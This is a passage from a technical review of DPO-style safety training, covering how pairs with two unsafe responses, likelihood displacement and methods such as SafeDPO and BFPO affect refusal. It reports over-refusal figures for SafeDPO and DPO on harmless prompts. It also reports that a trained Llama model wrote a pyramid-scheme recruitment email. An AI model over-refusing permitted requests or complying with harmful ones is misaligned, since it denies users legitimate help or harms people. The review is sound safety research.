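$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(y)\big] - \beta \sum_{y \in S} \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

A true KL divergence can't be negative, but this partial sum can. If the policy lowers the probability of every sampled response, each logarithm becomes negative and the penalty turns into a bonus. For the sampled responses, the solution has the form

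$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y) - \lambda}{\beta} - 1\right),$$

where $\lambda$ is at least as large as the highest reward among the responses that nobody sampled. It follows that any sampled response whose reward is no higher than that ends up with at most $1/e$, or 37%, of its reference probability. This applies to chosen and rejected responses alike. Under the full KL penalty, the $-1$ appears for every response and disappears when the probabilities are normalised.

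Both $\lambda$ and the $-1$ cancel when we take the ratio of two sampled responses. Substituting this solution into the Bradley-Terry model therefore gives the ordinary DPO loss. An objective with a penalty on all responses and one with a penalty on only sampled responses lead to the same loss but have different optimal policies.

In the running example, with A and B as the sampled responses and $\beta = 1$, the second optimum under the true rewards lowers A to 0.4% and B to 0.7%, and gives D the remaining 98.9%. This would be an excellent result, but it depends on D's reward, which no comparison has measured. If a learned reward instead gives 1 to B and 0 to everything else, B stays at exactly 38%, A falls to 22%, and the objective does not depend on how the remaining 40% is split among refusals, other recipes and gibberish.

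The proof describes the optimum of an objective that is compatible with DPO. It doesn't show that gradient descent on the DPO loss reaches that optimum, and Asadi and colleagues say only that it hints at why the fall happens. When they trained Zephyr-7B on UltraFeedback, the summed log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses did drop sharply. But a larger $\beta$ kept the model closer to the reference policy, as measured on 32 fresh samples per test prompt, so the missing penalty didn't let the model drift arbitrarily. They suggest that DPO does little to push a model towards responses very different from the sampled ones. If that is right, the probability lost by A and B would go mainly to similar text, which for a dangerous prompt means more harmful recipes.

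### Remedies that assume a good chosen response

Both papers propose ways to stop the chosen response from falling. C2-DPO adds the constraint

$$\varphi(\pi_\theta(y_w)) + \varphi(\pi_\theta(y_l)) = \varphi(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)) + \varphi(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l))$$

for some monotonic function $\varphi$, so that one probability can fall only if the other rises. Cho and colleagues' method, Bounded-DPO, replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture of the trained and reference policies' probabilities, so pushing it to zero no longer pays off without limit. For a single pair, they prove that the best policy gives the chosen response a probability of 1.

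These changes are sensible when the chosen response is good. Bounded-DPO raised the IFEval score from 25.3 to 27.2 on the small Qwen model and from 72.7 to 74.3 on a 7-billion-parameter one. But on a pair like A and B, its ideal policy always gives B. The C2-DPO constraint would also guarantee that B's probability rises, and if $\varphi$ is the probability itself, it fixes the combined share of A and B at 98%. A common alternative, adding a supervised term that imitates the chosen response, has the same problem. When both responses are unsafe, all three remedies rule out the one outcome we would want, in which both become less likely and safe ones become more likely.

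### What happened when both responses were refusals

To find out where the probability goes, Razin and colleagues first used single-word responses. They trained small models to express agreement or disagreement with a statement, then ran DPO on one prompt at a time. The table shows the largest drop at any point in training, averaged over runs.

| Model | Preference | Probability of the preferred word | Words that gained |
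|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Other spellings of "no", but also "Yes" |

Only the spelling changed in the first case, which is harmless. The last case is alarming because a model that learned to prefer one form of disagreement over another began to agree, though only temporarily. After five steps, "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average, but by step 25 the largest gain was 0.90, for "no" with a leading space. Real training runs are often short, so even a temporary reversal could matter.

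A language model scores each word by how well the word's vector matches the model's internal state. Training on a pair moves that state along the difference between the two words' vectors, so whatever the vectors have in common cancels. For "No" minus "Never" in Gemma-2B, the part of the difference along the vector for "No" has length 0.16, and the part at right angles to it has length 3.14. Training on this pair therefore moves the state mostly in directions that have little to do with "No", which raises the score of any word whose vector points in those directions.

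The same reasoning suggests that when the chosen and rejected responses are both harmful, the harm they share largely cancels out of the training signal. If the chosen response differs from the rejected one mainly in being vaguer, training makes vague text more likely, whether it is a refusal, a vague recipe or nonsense.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score called CHES. If $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the sums of the model's internal states over the words of the chosen and rejected responses, the score is

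$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \|H^+\|^2.$$

When models were trained on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores, the chosen responses' probabilities always fell more for the groups with higher scores. The edit distance between the two responses didn't predict these falls. Scores were often high when the rejected response was longer. A, the detailed recipe, is presumably longer than B, so a pair like this would be prone to displacement.

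Their main experiment, on safety, used two models that already refused most harmful requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They sampled two responses to each prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. They ranked refusals above non-refusals and used PairRM, a general reward model, to break ties. In over 70% of pairs, both responses were refusals.

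After one epoch of DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, although the training should have made both models refuse more. Refusal rates on test prompts fell similarly. For example, Llama wrote an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, which it had twice declined to do before training.

Razin and colleagues then tried three changes:

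| Training | Change in log-probability of chosen responses, Gemma | Same, Llama | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO on the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose |
| DPO plus imitation of the chosen response | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on human-labelled refusals against non-refusals | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |

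In the second row, the chosen refusals became much less likely, yet the models refused more often, so other refusals must have become more likely. A fall in the chosen response's probability is therefore not dangerous in itself. For A and B, it could even be good, provided that safe responses become more likely.

The filter's success is hard to interpret because the filtered run probably made only one update, compared with about a dozen for the full dataset. The training set had about 370 prompts, so 5% is roughly 18 pairs, which fit into a single batch of 32. Some of the filtered run's advantage may come from stopping early, although that alone wouldn't explain why refusals increased.

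### How much does the quality of the chosen response matter?

If the probability can go almost anywhere, perhaps the best protection is a good chosen response. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested this for general quality. The researchers started from an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, ranked five responses to each prompt with a reward model, and trained on different combinations of those responses. The scores are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

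| Chosen | Rejected | UltraFeedback | Open Assistant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 15.2 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 17.0 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 17.4 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 20.9 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 19.2 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 19.3 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 19.6 |

On UltraFeedback, improving the chosen response from low to best added 10.7 points, while changing the rejected one made a difference of at most 2.9. In another experiment, which kept the chosen responses the same, using worse rejected ones added only 0.8 to 1.4 points. This is good evidence that the chosen response matters more than the rejected one for ordinary quality.

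The "low over worst" row is the nearest equivalent to B over A. These pairs doubled the win rate on UltraFeedback, so a model can learn from two comparatively poor responses. On Open Assistant 2 the gain was small, and the IFEval score dropped from 74.3 to 66.5. However, a "low" response is the second worst of five answers and may be acceptable. The benchmarks also don't measure refusal of dangerous requests.

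Pan and colleagues also analyse a version of DPO in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the rejected ones come from the model as it trains. For small $\beta$, its gradient is approximately that of supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, plus a weak KL penalty. In their tests, the two methods scored 37.6 and 35.8 on AlpacaEval 2 with UltraFeedback. If the chosen response is B, this version of DPO approximately trains the model to imitate a harmful recipe. It would train the model to prefer B even to its own refusals.

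They also prove that DPO doesn't change the probability of a response that never appears in the comparisons, much like the zero push on D when annotators compare only A and B. But in real models, Razin and colleagues saw large changes in the probability of responses outside the training data.

Better-written chosen responses can lead to poorer safety. *More is Less* (2025) compared pairs that set GPT-4o's responses against the model's own with pairs in which the model wrote both responses and a reward model ranked them. Using GPT-4o's responses often led to poorer safety, even though the training loss fell readily. The suggested reason is that superficial differences between the two models' writing are easy to learn and have little to do with harm. This limits how far Pan and colleagues' finding extends to safety.

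Making the chosen response a refusal isn't sufficient either. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, describes three failed attempts to teach refusal with DPO. In one of them, the model ranked almost every training pair correctly, but its freely generated answers didn't change. The report attributes this to DPO comparing two complete texts, whereas behaviour depends largely on the first word the model generates. If the model strongly favours a compliant opening, it may never reach the text whose probability has changed. Training on both-unsafe pairs could fail in the same way, widening the margin between A and B without any visible effect.

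### Which experiments isolate pairs without a safe response?

Most of these results are only indirect evidence about pairs in which both responses are unsafe, because UltraFeedback is general chat data and over 70% of the pairs in the SORRY-Bench experiment consisted of two refusals.

Razin and colleagues found no sign that comparing two harmful responses makes a model refuse, even though comparing two refusals can make it comply. They trained the same two models separately on the pairs with two refusals and on the pairs with two non-refusals. In both cases the chosen responses became less likely and the refusal rates dropped, much as they had with the full dataset. So the probability that the non-refusals lost did not, on balance, go to refusals.

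This is the closest test of both-unsafe pairs among these experiments, but it has several limits:

- Razin and colleagues give no separate figures for the two kinds of pair.
- Fewer than about 110 pairs contained any non-refusal, so the group with two was small.
- A non-refusal isn't always harmful, and PairRM ranked the responses by general quality instead of by harm. (Random ranking of ties in the full dataset gave similar results, which suggests that the order wasn't the main cause.)
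- Both models already refused most requests. A model with a safe mass of 2%, like the one in the running example, has few refusals left to lose and might respond differently.

There is also evidence from reward models. In *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to score the safety of responses. In preliminary experiments, adding the both-safe and both-unsafe pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF made the model less accurate on their own test set. They read some of these pairs, found little difference in safety between the two responses, and concluded that the labels were adding noise. They therefore kept only pairs with one safe and one unsafe response.

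This is plausible. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 27% of the labels on A–B pairs favour the worse response, compared with 2% on A–D pairs. But Zhang and colleagues added the two kinds of pair together and published no figures, so the loss of accuracy could have come mainly from the both-safe pairs. Their test also measured how well the reward model tells safe from unsafe responses. A reward model could get worse at this and still get better at ranking two harmful responses.

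Later experiments train policies instead of reward models. Guan and colleagues compare filtered pairs with the original ones, and Kim and colleagues' tests of SafeDPO include filtered-data baselines. Both studies show the effect of removing both-unsafe pairs along with others, but not the effect of training on both-unsafe pairs alone.

An older result also points to similarity as the problem. *Safer-Instruct* (2023) found that DPO on HH-RLHF did not make a model more harmless than supervised training already had, while DPO on a dataset with more contrasting responses did. The paper suggests that the responses in each HH-RLHF pair were too alike because one model probably wrote both. But Kumar and colleagues' audit found that most HH-RLHF pairs contain two safe responses, so this result is weak evidence about pairs of harmful responses.

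The most encouraging evidence comes from outside safety. *Varying Shades of Wrong* (Yao, Ding and colleagues, 2024) trained models only on pairs of wrong answers, with the less wrong one as the chosen response. Across seven models and eight datasets, the trained models gave less wrong answers and sometimes correct ones. This isolates the "both bad" condition far better than the safety experiments do, and it shows that such training can produce more than a milder version of the same mistake. The result may not carry over to safety, however, because refusing a dangerous request is a different kind of response from answering it less harmfully. A less wrong answer is a step towards the correct one, and the model may already contain much of the information needed to reach it.

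A direct test for safety would use pairs in which a judge has labelled both responses harmful, ranked by severity. It would start from a model that rarely refuses and count refusals, helpful safe answers, harmful answers and broken text separately, because a change in the refusal rate alone doesn't show how the other three changed.

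## How do safety-constrained methods treat a pair with no safe response?

Safety labels record that A and B are both unacceptable, which a comparison between them does not. A method that uses these labels still needs a rule for handling the comparison. This is awkward because the comparison usually reflects helpfulness, and most annotators would find A, the detailed recipe, more helpful than the vaguer B. Suppose A's helpfulness reward is 1 higher than B's, so that 73% of annotators choose A.

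SafeDPO and BSO, both from 2026, train the policy directly on pairs with safety labels. *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (BFPO; Zhang, Torr and colleagues, 2024) does the same but ranks all responses in a single order. Safe RLHF (Dai and colleagues, 2023) trains a separate model of harm and then uses reinforcement learning.

| Method | What it does with A and B |
|---|---|
| SafeDPO | Discards the pair |
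| BSO | Ranks A above B in its theory, but discards the pair in practice |
| BFPO | Ranks B above A |
| Safe RLHF | Ranks A above B for helpfulness, and gives both a cost above zero, with A's the higher |

### Keep, swap or discard

Kim and colleagues transform the dataset before training. If the more helpful response is safe, SafeDPO keeps the pair as it is. If only the less helpful response is safe, SafeDPO swaps the labels so that the safe response wins. If neither is safe, it discards the pair. The policy then trains on the remaining pairs with the ordinary DPO loss, except for a margin $\Delta$ on mixed pairs (those with one safe and one unsafe response):

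$$-\log \sigma(z - \Delta), \qquad z = \beta\,[h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)].$$

The margin increases the weight of mixed pairs in training. Each pair's weight is $\sigma(\Delta - z)$, which at the usual setting of $\Delta = 10$ starts near 1 instead of 0.5. At $\beta = 0.1$, the weight stays above 0.5 until the log-ratio of the two responses has moved by 100. Kim and colleagues prove that the margin doesn't change the optimum. The safe response is preferred in every mixed pair, so the loss pushes the ratio towards infinity with or without the margin. A very large margin can still harm training, and they saw helpfulness fall at $\Delta = 50$.

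### Does the theory require discarding?

Kim and colleagues argue that discarding both-unsafe pairs loses nothing. They imagine annotators whose choices follow a reward of −∞ for every unsafe response, and claim that the DPO loss on those choices equals the SafeDPO loss exactly. This works for mixed pairs. For A and B, however, the reward gap would be −∞ − (−∞), which is undefined, so the Bradley-Terry model gives no probability that either response wins. Kim and colleagues exclude such pairs from the distribution of the preference data in their proof, on the grounds that unsafe responses have zero weight under the optimal policy.

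This step isn't convincing. The reference policy produced the pairs, so they are in the data whatever the optimal policy would do. A mixed pair also contains an unsafe response with zero weight, so the argument would exclude mixed pairs too, yet the proof keeps them.

A finite penalty avoids the undefined gap. Let $s(y)$ be 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one, and let $C$ be the penalty that Nguyen and colleagues subtract from the reward of each unsafe response in BSO. The gap between two penalised rewards is

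$$\big[r(y_1) - C s(y_1)\big] - \big[r(y_2) - C s(y_2)\big] = r(y_1) - r(y_2) - C\,\big[s(y_1) - s(y_2)\big].$$

When both responses are unsafe, the last bracket is zero and $C$ cancels. Annotators who followed the penalised reward would prefer A to B 73% of the time whether $C$ is 10 or 10 million, so the limit is well defined and isn't "no preference". Swapping, by contrast, does approximate a large penalty. If an unsafe response is 1 point more helpful than a safe one, a penalty of 10 makes annotators prefer the safe one 99.99% of the time.

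Nguyen and colleagues derive BSO from this penalised reward. Their loss measures the distance between two ratios, one from the annotators' choices and one from the policy's probabilities. Different distance formulas give different losses, including SafeDPO's. The derivation treats pairs with two unsafe responses like any others, but the practical algorithm drops them.

They give two reasons for transforming the data. The first is that a large $C$ makes the gradients explode or vanish. This justifies swapping but not dropping A–B pairs, because $C$ has no effect on them. The second is that the safe optimum gives both responses almost no probability, so their order provides no useful training signal. This is a fair description of the end of training, but at the start, the reference policy in the running example gives A and B 98% of its probability, so an update on them could do a lot of good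 or harm.

Discarding pairs in which both responses are unsafe can lose information about safety. Suppose A and B are unsafe, C is safe, and annotators compare A with B, B with C, and C with D, but never A with a safe response. If the developer keeps the A–B pairs, they fix the ratio of A's probability to B's. C always beats B, which drives B's probability to zero, so A's must go to zero too. If the developer discards the A–B pairs, no remaining pair contains A, and a policy that gives A 90% of the time can fit the data as well as one that never gives it. Nguyen and colleagues' proof rules this out by assuming that the data cover all responses. Real datasets contain a tiny fraction of all possible responses, so only generalisation from similar text would protect the model from producing A.

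Discarding both-unsafe pairs is therefore a design choice. It may well be a good one, but the equivalence proof doesn't settle that.

### A safe reference policy and a safe dataset

Both-unsafe pairs would matter less if safe responses were always easy to find. SafeDPO's theory assumes something that sounds similar. For some fixed $\delta > 0$ and every prompt $x$,

$$\sum_{y\ \text{safe}} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \ge \delta.$$

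Kim and colleagues use "feasibility" to mean that the reference policy assigns some probability to safe responses. If it assigns them none on a given prompt, the safe optimum doesn't exist for that prompt, because every safe policy is infinitely far from the reference policy in KL divergence.

The same $\delta$ must also hold for every prompt. If every prompt had some safe mass but the amount became arbitrarily small across prompts, no single finite penalty would keep the unsafe share below, say, 1% for all of them.

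The feasibility assumption concerns the reference policy, but SafeDPO learns only from sampled pairs. If both responses are unsafe in every pair for a prompt, the loss on that prompt is zero for any policy, however harmful. If the reference policy has a 2% chance of giving a safe response, this happens to 67% of prompts even with ten independent pairs per prompt.

### One order for all responses

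BFPO keeps the pairs that SafeDPO discards. Zhang and colleagues rank helpful safe responses first, then unhelpful safe ones, then unhelpful harmful ones, and helpful harmful ones last. When both responses are unsafe, BFPO therefore prefers the less helpful one, because a response that fails to help with a crime is better than one that succeeds.

To put this order into practice, they give each pair a target $g$ that depends on the two safety labels, and minimise the squared error

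$$\left(h_\theta(y_1) - h_\theta(y_2) - \frac{g}{\tau}\right)^2,$$

where $y_1$ is the more helpful response and $\tau$ plays the role of $\beta$. The target is 1.5 if $y_1$ is safe, minus 0.5 if $y_2$ is safe, minus a constant $\alpha$. In their experiments $\alpha$ is 0.5:

| More helpful response | Less helpful response | Target $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 1 |
| Safe | Safe | 0.5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | −0.5 |
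| Unsafe | Safe | −1 |

The constant decides what happens to A and B. At $\alpha = 0$ the target for a both-unsafe pair is zero, so training would hold their ratio where the reference policy has it. A positive $\alpha$ favours B. (Zhang and colleagues write that negative values are useful for distinguishing unsafe samples, but a negative value would favour A.)

In a test on four artificial actions, two safe and two unsafe, BFPO recovers the intended order, while DPO recovers only the order of helpfulness. We can calculate the effect of the both-unsafe pair. With $\tau = 1$, a uniform reference policy and equal weight on every pair, the best policy gives the worse unsafe action a probability of 11.8% and the milder one 15.1%. Without the both-unsafe pair, each gets 13.4%. The total unsafe share is 26.9% with the pair and 26.7% without it, so the pair shifts probability from the worse harm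 to the milder one but barely changes the total.

Zhang and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B on an equal mix of UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF. BFPO gave harmless responses to 95.2% of the harmful prompts in their tests, compared with 39.7% for DPO on the same mix. Setting $\alpha$ to zero lowered BFPO's rate to 92.9%. Because $\alpha$ shifts the targets of all four kinds of pair, the small benefit of a nonzero $\alpha$ could come from any of them, not necessarily from ranking harmful responses.

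Another experiment used about 1,500 prompts to which the chat model Zephyr-7B had given harmful responses. SafeDPO would discard the most pairs on these prompts. BFPO raised the share of harmless responses from 62.9% to 88.8%, and DPO raised it to 74.4%. Again, the comparison doesn't separate the both-unsafe pairs from the mixed ones.

### A cost with a fixed zero

Safe RLHF learns from the safety labels themselves. It trains a reward model on helpfulness comparisons and a cost model on two further kinds of data, comparisons of harmlessness and a safe-or-unsafe label for each response. If $y_h$ is the more harmful response in a pair, $y_m$ is the milder one, and the label $\ell$ is +1 for unsafe and −1 for safe, the cost model's loss is

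$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(c(y_h) - c(y_m)\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\ell_h\, c(y_h)\big) + \log \sigma\big(\ell_m\, c(y_m)\big)\big].$$

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss, with cost in place of reward. The second term pushes the cost of every unsafe response above zero and the cost of every safe response below zero. In effect, the second term compares each response with an imaginary one on the border between safe and unsafe.

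A–B comparisons determine only the difference between the two rewards, but the label term also constrains their absolute levels. Rewards of 0 for A and 1 for B fit the comparisons as well as −9 and −8, although only the second choice made the regularised optimum safe. The corresponding costs are 0 and −1 for the first choice and 9 and 8 for the second, and the comparison term is 0.31 for both. Adding the label term raises the total loss to 2.32 for the first choice but leaves it at 0.31 for the second, so training the cost model now favours the second, which leads to a safe policy.

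However, the second option leads to a safe policy only if C and D have a much lower cost than A and B, such as zero. A cost model trained only on unsafe responses can minimise the label term by giving every response a high cost, including refusals. A cost that is the same for every response has no effect on the policy. The cost model therefore needs safe examples, but they can come from other prompts. Zero cost means the same thing for every prompt, so a model trained to give refusals a low cost on one prompt can do the same on another where annotators saw only A and B. Bradley-Terry rewards can't be compared across prompts in this way because each prompt has its own arbitrary constant.

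Safe RLHF then trains the policy by reinforcement learning on the policy's own samples. It raises a multiplier on the cost while the average cost is above a set limit and lowers it once the average is below. In Kim and colleagues' measurements, Safe RLHF took almost ten hours to train, compared with 23 minutes for SafeDPO. Unlike SafeDPO, Safe RLHF also needs the harmlessness comparisons.

### Do the experiments test discarding?

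Kim and colleagues compared the methods on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, which has about 27,000 training pairs. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on the dataset and used the resulting model as the reference policy. The table shows the share of harmless responses on test prompts, according to a publicly available cost model and to GPT-4. Helpfulness is scaled so that the fine-tuned model scores 0 and DPO trained on helpfulness scores 10.

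| Training | Both-unsafe pairs | Harmless, cost model | Harmless, GPT-4 | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | | 45.5% | 53.0% | 0 |
| DPO on helpfulness | More helpful wins | 37.6% | 43.4% | 10 |
| DPO on harmlessness | Less harmful wins | 75.7% | 83.8% | 0.5 |
| DPO, safe winners only | Dropped | 49.8% | 58.7% | 9.1 |
| Safe RLHF | Used in both models | 89.0% | 96.6% | 4.2 |
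| SafeDPO | Dropped | 96.9% | 100% | 4.6 |

SafeDPO's result is impressive for such a simple method. Across models from 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, between 95.5% and 97.9% of its responses were harmless. Human annotators judged 94% of its responses safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 43% for the fine-tuned model. They found only half of its responses helpful, compared with 87% for the fine-tuned model, but they had been told to count a safe alternative to a harmful request as unhelpful.

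The most informative baseline, in the fourth row, keeps only pairs whose more helpful response is safe, and it barely improves on fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues conclude that filtering alone is not enough. But SafeDPO also discards pairs in which both responses are unsafe, so comparing it with this baseline doesn't show the effect of discarding them. The two methods differ in the margin and in the pairs that SafeDPO swaps. With the margin set to 10 for both, the baseline reached 62% and SafeDPO reached 97% in the same set of runs, so the swapped pairs account for most of the gap.

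The swapped pairs may matter so much because they are the only ones in which helpfulness and safety conflict. In the baseline's data, the winner is always both safe and more helpful, so a model can get every label right by learning to be helpful, without learning anything about safety.

In an appendix, Kim and colleagues add the margin to DPO on harmlessness, which gives a better test of discarding both-unsafe pairs. This version keeps those pairs and treats the less harmful response as the preferred one. On mixed pairs it presumably agrees with SafeDPO, since the safe response should also be the less harmful one. Its harmless share was 93.9%, against SafeDPO's 97.2%. The difference was probably larger without a margin. DPO on harmlessness reached 77%, while Kim and colleagues describe SafeDPO as comparable to Safe RLHF, which was at 89%.

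This suggests that discarding both-unsafe pairs doesn't harm safety and may help a little. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of discarding them, because the two methods also label both-safe pairs differently, one by harmlessness and the other by helpfulness. That difference could explain why SafeDPO was more helpful (4.9 against 3.4), and it might affect safety too.

BSO's experiments can't settle the matter, because BSO and SafeDPO discard the same pairs. Nguyen and colleagues trained models of half a billion and 3 billion parameters on the same dataset, and BSO beat SafeDPO and Safe RLHF on both helpfulness and safety. The size of the penalty $C$ mattered a good deal. On the smaller model, $C = 30$ worked best, and the share of harmless responses fell once $C$ reached 40. Their preferred loss gives mixed pairs far more weight than SafeDPO does. At $C = 30$, its formula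 gives a mixed pair a starting weight of about $10^{15}$, compared with 0.5 for a pair of two safe responses. They cap the size of each update, which must do a lot to keep training stable.

In *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025) report less favourable results for ranking harmful responses. They retested BFPO and Safe RLHF on PKU-SafeRLHF and added their own simple baseline, which ranks two safe responses by helpfulness and all other pairs by harmlessness. This baseline is SafeDPO without the margin, except that it keeps pairs in which both responses are unsafe. The table gives the average harmlessness score from the cost model, where a score below zero is on the unsafe side.

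| Model | BFPO | Liang and colleagues' baseline | Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −1.58 | −0.17 | 5.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.59 | −0.45 | 5.44 |
| Mistral-7B | −1.52 | −0.47 | 1.69 |

The two methods that rank harmful responses directly in the policy's loss both score slightly unsafe on average. SafeDPO scored 5.97 on the same cost model in Kim and colleagues' test. This gap can't be attributed to the both-unsafe pairs, because the base models and training settings differ and the baseline has no margin, but it points in the same direction as the appendix result. Safe RLHF also learns from those pairs and does well here, although it lost a lot of helpfulness on Mistral-7B.

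### Does discarding cause over-refusal?

SafeDPO's safety comes with more refusals of harmless requests. XSTest includes 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. Kim and colleagues' model fully or partly refused 12.4% of these, while no other method refused more than 4%. They attribute this to the hard constraint, which doesn't allow for borderline responses.

Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, found the same problem on a larger scale. They trained eight base models of 7 to 12 billion parameters with several methods, including their own, Suan. The table averages the results over the eight models. HarmBench is a set of harmful requests, and OR-Bench is a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

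| Training | HarmBench: unsafe responses | XSTest: harmless requests refused | OR-Bench: harmless requests refused | Answer quality, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 39.6% | 4.2% | 1.9% | 4.31 |
| DPO | 4.8% | 25.3% | 31.7% | 3.93 |
| SafeDPO | 5.1% | 17.7% | 20.6% | 3.15 |
| Suan | 11.6% | 7.4% | 4.0% | 4.37 |

Plain DPO refused harmless requests even more often than SafeDPO did, on every model except Gemma-2. DPO has no hard constraint, so the constraint can't fully explain the refusals. Discarding both-unsafe pairs is also an unlikely cause. A simpler explanation is the training data. Cherednichenko and Klypa appear to have given DPO only pairs that prefer a safe response over an unsafe one, and the prompts in PKU-SafeRLHF are harmful by design. Such pairs rarely penalise a refusal. SafeDPO also trains on pairs of safe responses in which the more helpful one is preferred,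 which may be why it refuses less.

The drop in answer quality under SafeDPO is more worrying. On Gemma-2, the quality score fell from 4.37 to 2.13. A model that writes poor text will also write poor instructions for causing harm, so some of the apparent safety may come from a general loss of writing ability. Cherednichenko and Klypa trained small adapters on compressed models, a very different set-up from Kim and colleagues', and the large margin may have worked poorly with it.

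Suan reduces over-refusal with a regulariser that pulls both responses in a pair back towards their reference probabilities, but it leaves more than twice as many unsafe responses as DPO or SafeDPO on HarmBench. For A and B, the regulariser would be counterproductive because it would hold their combined probability near 98%.

### Which prompts lose their data?

Discarding a pair with no safe response is easiest to defend when the only label is helpfulness. Training on "A beats B" then teaches the model to cause harm more effectively, and in Kim and colleagues' tests, DPO on helpfulness lowered the share of harmless responses from 45.5% to 37.6%. A harmlessness label avoids rewarding the worse response, but it still rewards B, which is also unsafe. In the simplest model of the running example, that was enough to make safe responses even rarer.

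Discarding pairs with no safe response removes the most data from the prompts where the model is least often safe. Suppose the model responds safely 50% of the time on half the prompts in a dataset and 2% of the time on the other half. Discarding leaves 75% of the pairs on the first half but only 4% on the second. The second half then supplies 5% of the training pairs, although the model needs far more correction there. Between 41% and 82% of pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF are both-unsafe, depending on the judge, so the effect on a real dataset could be large.

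Generalisation can make up for some of this. In one of Kim and colleagues' comparisons, the reference policy, a fine-tuned model, gave unsafe responses to 435 of the 798 test prompts. The model trained with SafeDPO responded safely to 411 of those 435, so what it learned clearly carries over to prompts where the reference policy had failed. However, the reference policy was already safe almost half the time. A model whose responses were safe only 2% of the time on most dangerous prompts would have far fewer surviving pairs to generalise from, and none of these experiments started from such a model.

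A developer could reduce the imbalance by weighting the surviving pairs so that every prompt counts equally, but this doesn't help prompts with no surviving pairs. Discarding a both-unsafe pair also discards the two labels that mark A and B as unacceptable, which SafeDPO uses only to decide to remove the pair. A developer could instead drop the unhelpful comparison and use the labels to train the policy to make both responses less likely.

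## Can unsafe responses alone teach a model to be safe?

If a developer knows that A and B are both unacceptable, the natural target is the reference policy with its unacceptable responses removed, rather than a better ratio between A and B. Dymetman calls this the filtered model. In the running example, it gives C a probability of 75% and D a probability of 25%.

Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, derive this target by asking what the reference policy's responses look like given that they are good. If $p_{\text{bad}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a response is unacceptable, then

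$$\pi_{\text{target}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\big(1 - p_{\text{bad}}(y \mid x)\big)}{Z(x)}.$$

Comparisons between A and B left their total probability undetermined, whereas yes-or-no labels set it to zero. But the labels contain no information about whether C or D is preferred. Annotators would prefer D to C 73% of the time, yet the filtered model gives C three times as often as D. To correct that, the developer still needs comparisons between safe responses or some other measure of helpfulness.

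The labels also have to cover all of the unsafe probability mass. If annotators only ever saw A, removing it would leave B with 95% of the probability. As with the safe optimum, the reference policy must also give safe responses some probability, though in theory 2% works as well as 50%. In practice, training can only lower the probabilities of unsafe responses step by step, not delete them outright, so the starting point matters a great deal.

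### Why lowering probabilities isn't enough

The simplest way to use a negative label is to drop the chosen response from the DPO loss, which leaves

$$-\log \sigma\big(-\beta\, h_\theta(y_l)\big) = \log\big(1 + e^{\beta h_\theta(y_l)}\big).$$

This one-sided loss falls whenever the rejected response becomes less likely, regardless of which responses become more likely instead. This makes the problem behind likelihood displacement worse.

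In the earlier model with one score per response, a small step that lowers one response's probability raises every other response's score in proportion to that other response's current probability. C is three times as probable as D, so its score at first rises three times as fast, and the difference compounds. To reach the filtered model, the two scores would have to rise equally, which would keep the ratio of their probabilities at 3 to 1. The table shows the result of taking exact gradient steps until the total probability of the penalised responses falls to 1%.

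| Policy | A | B | C | D | Safe mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 60% | 38% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 2% |
| A removed, rest rescaled | 0 | 95% | 3.75% | 1.25% | 5% |
| A penalised | 1% | 98.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| A and B removed, rest rescaled | 0 | 0 | 75% | 25% | 100% |
| A and B penalised | 0.5% | 0.5% | 98.8% | 0.2% | 99% |

Penalising A alone makes the model less safe, because nearly all the probability moves to B, including most of what C and D had. Penalising both A and B makes the model safe, but it then almost always gives the bare refusal. D ends up less likely than before training, although nobody labelled it as bad.

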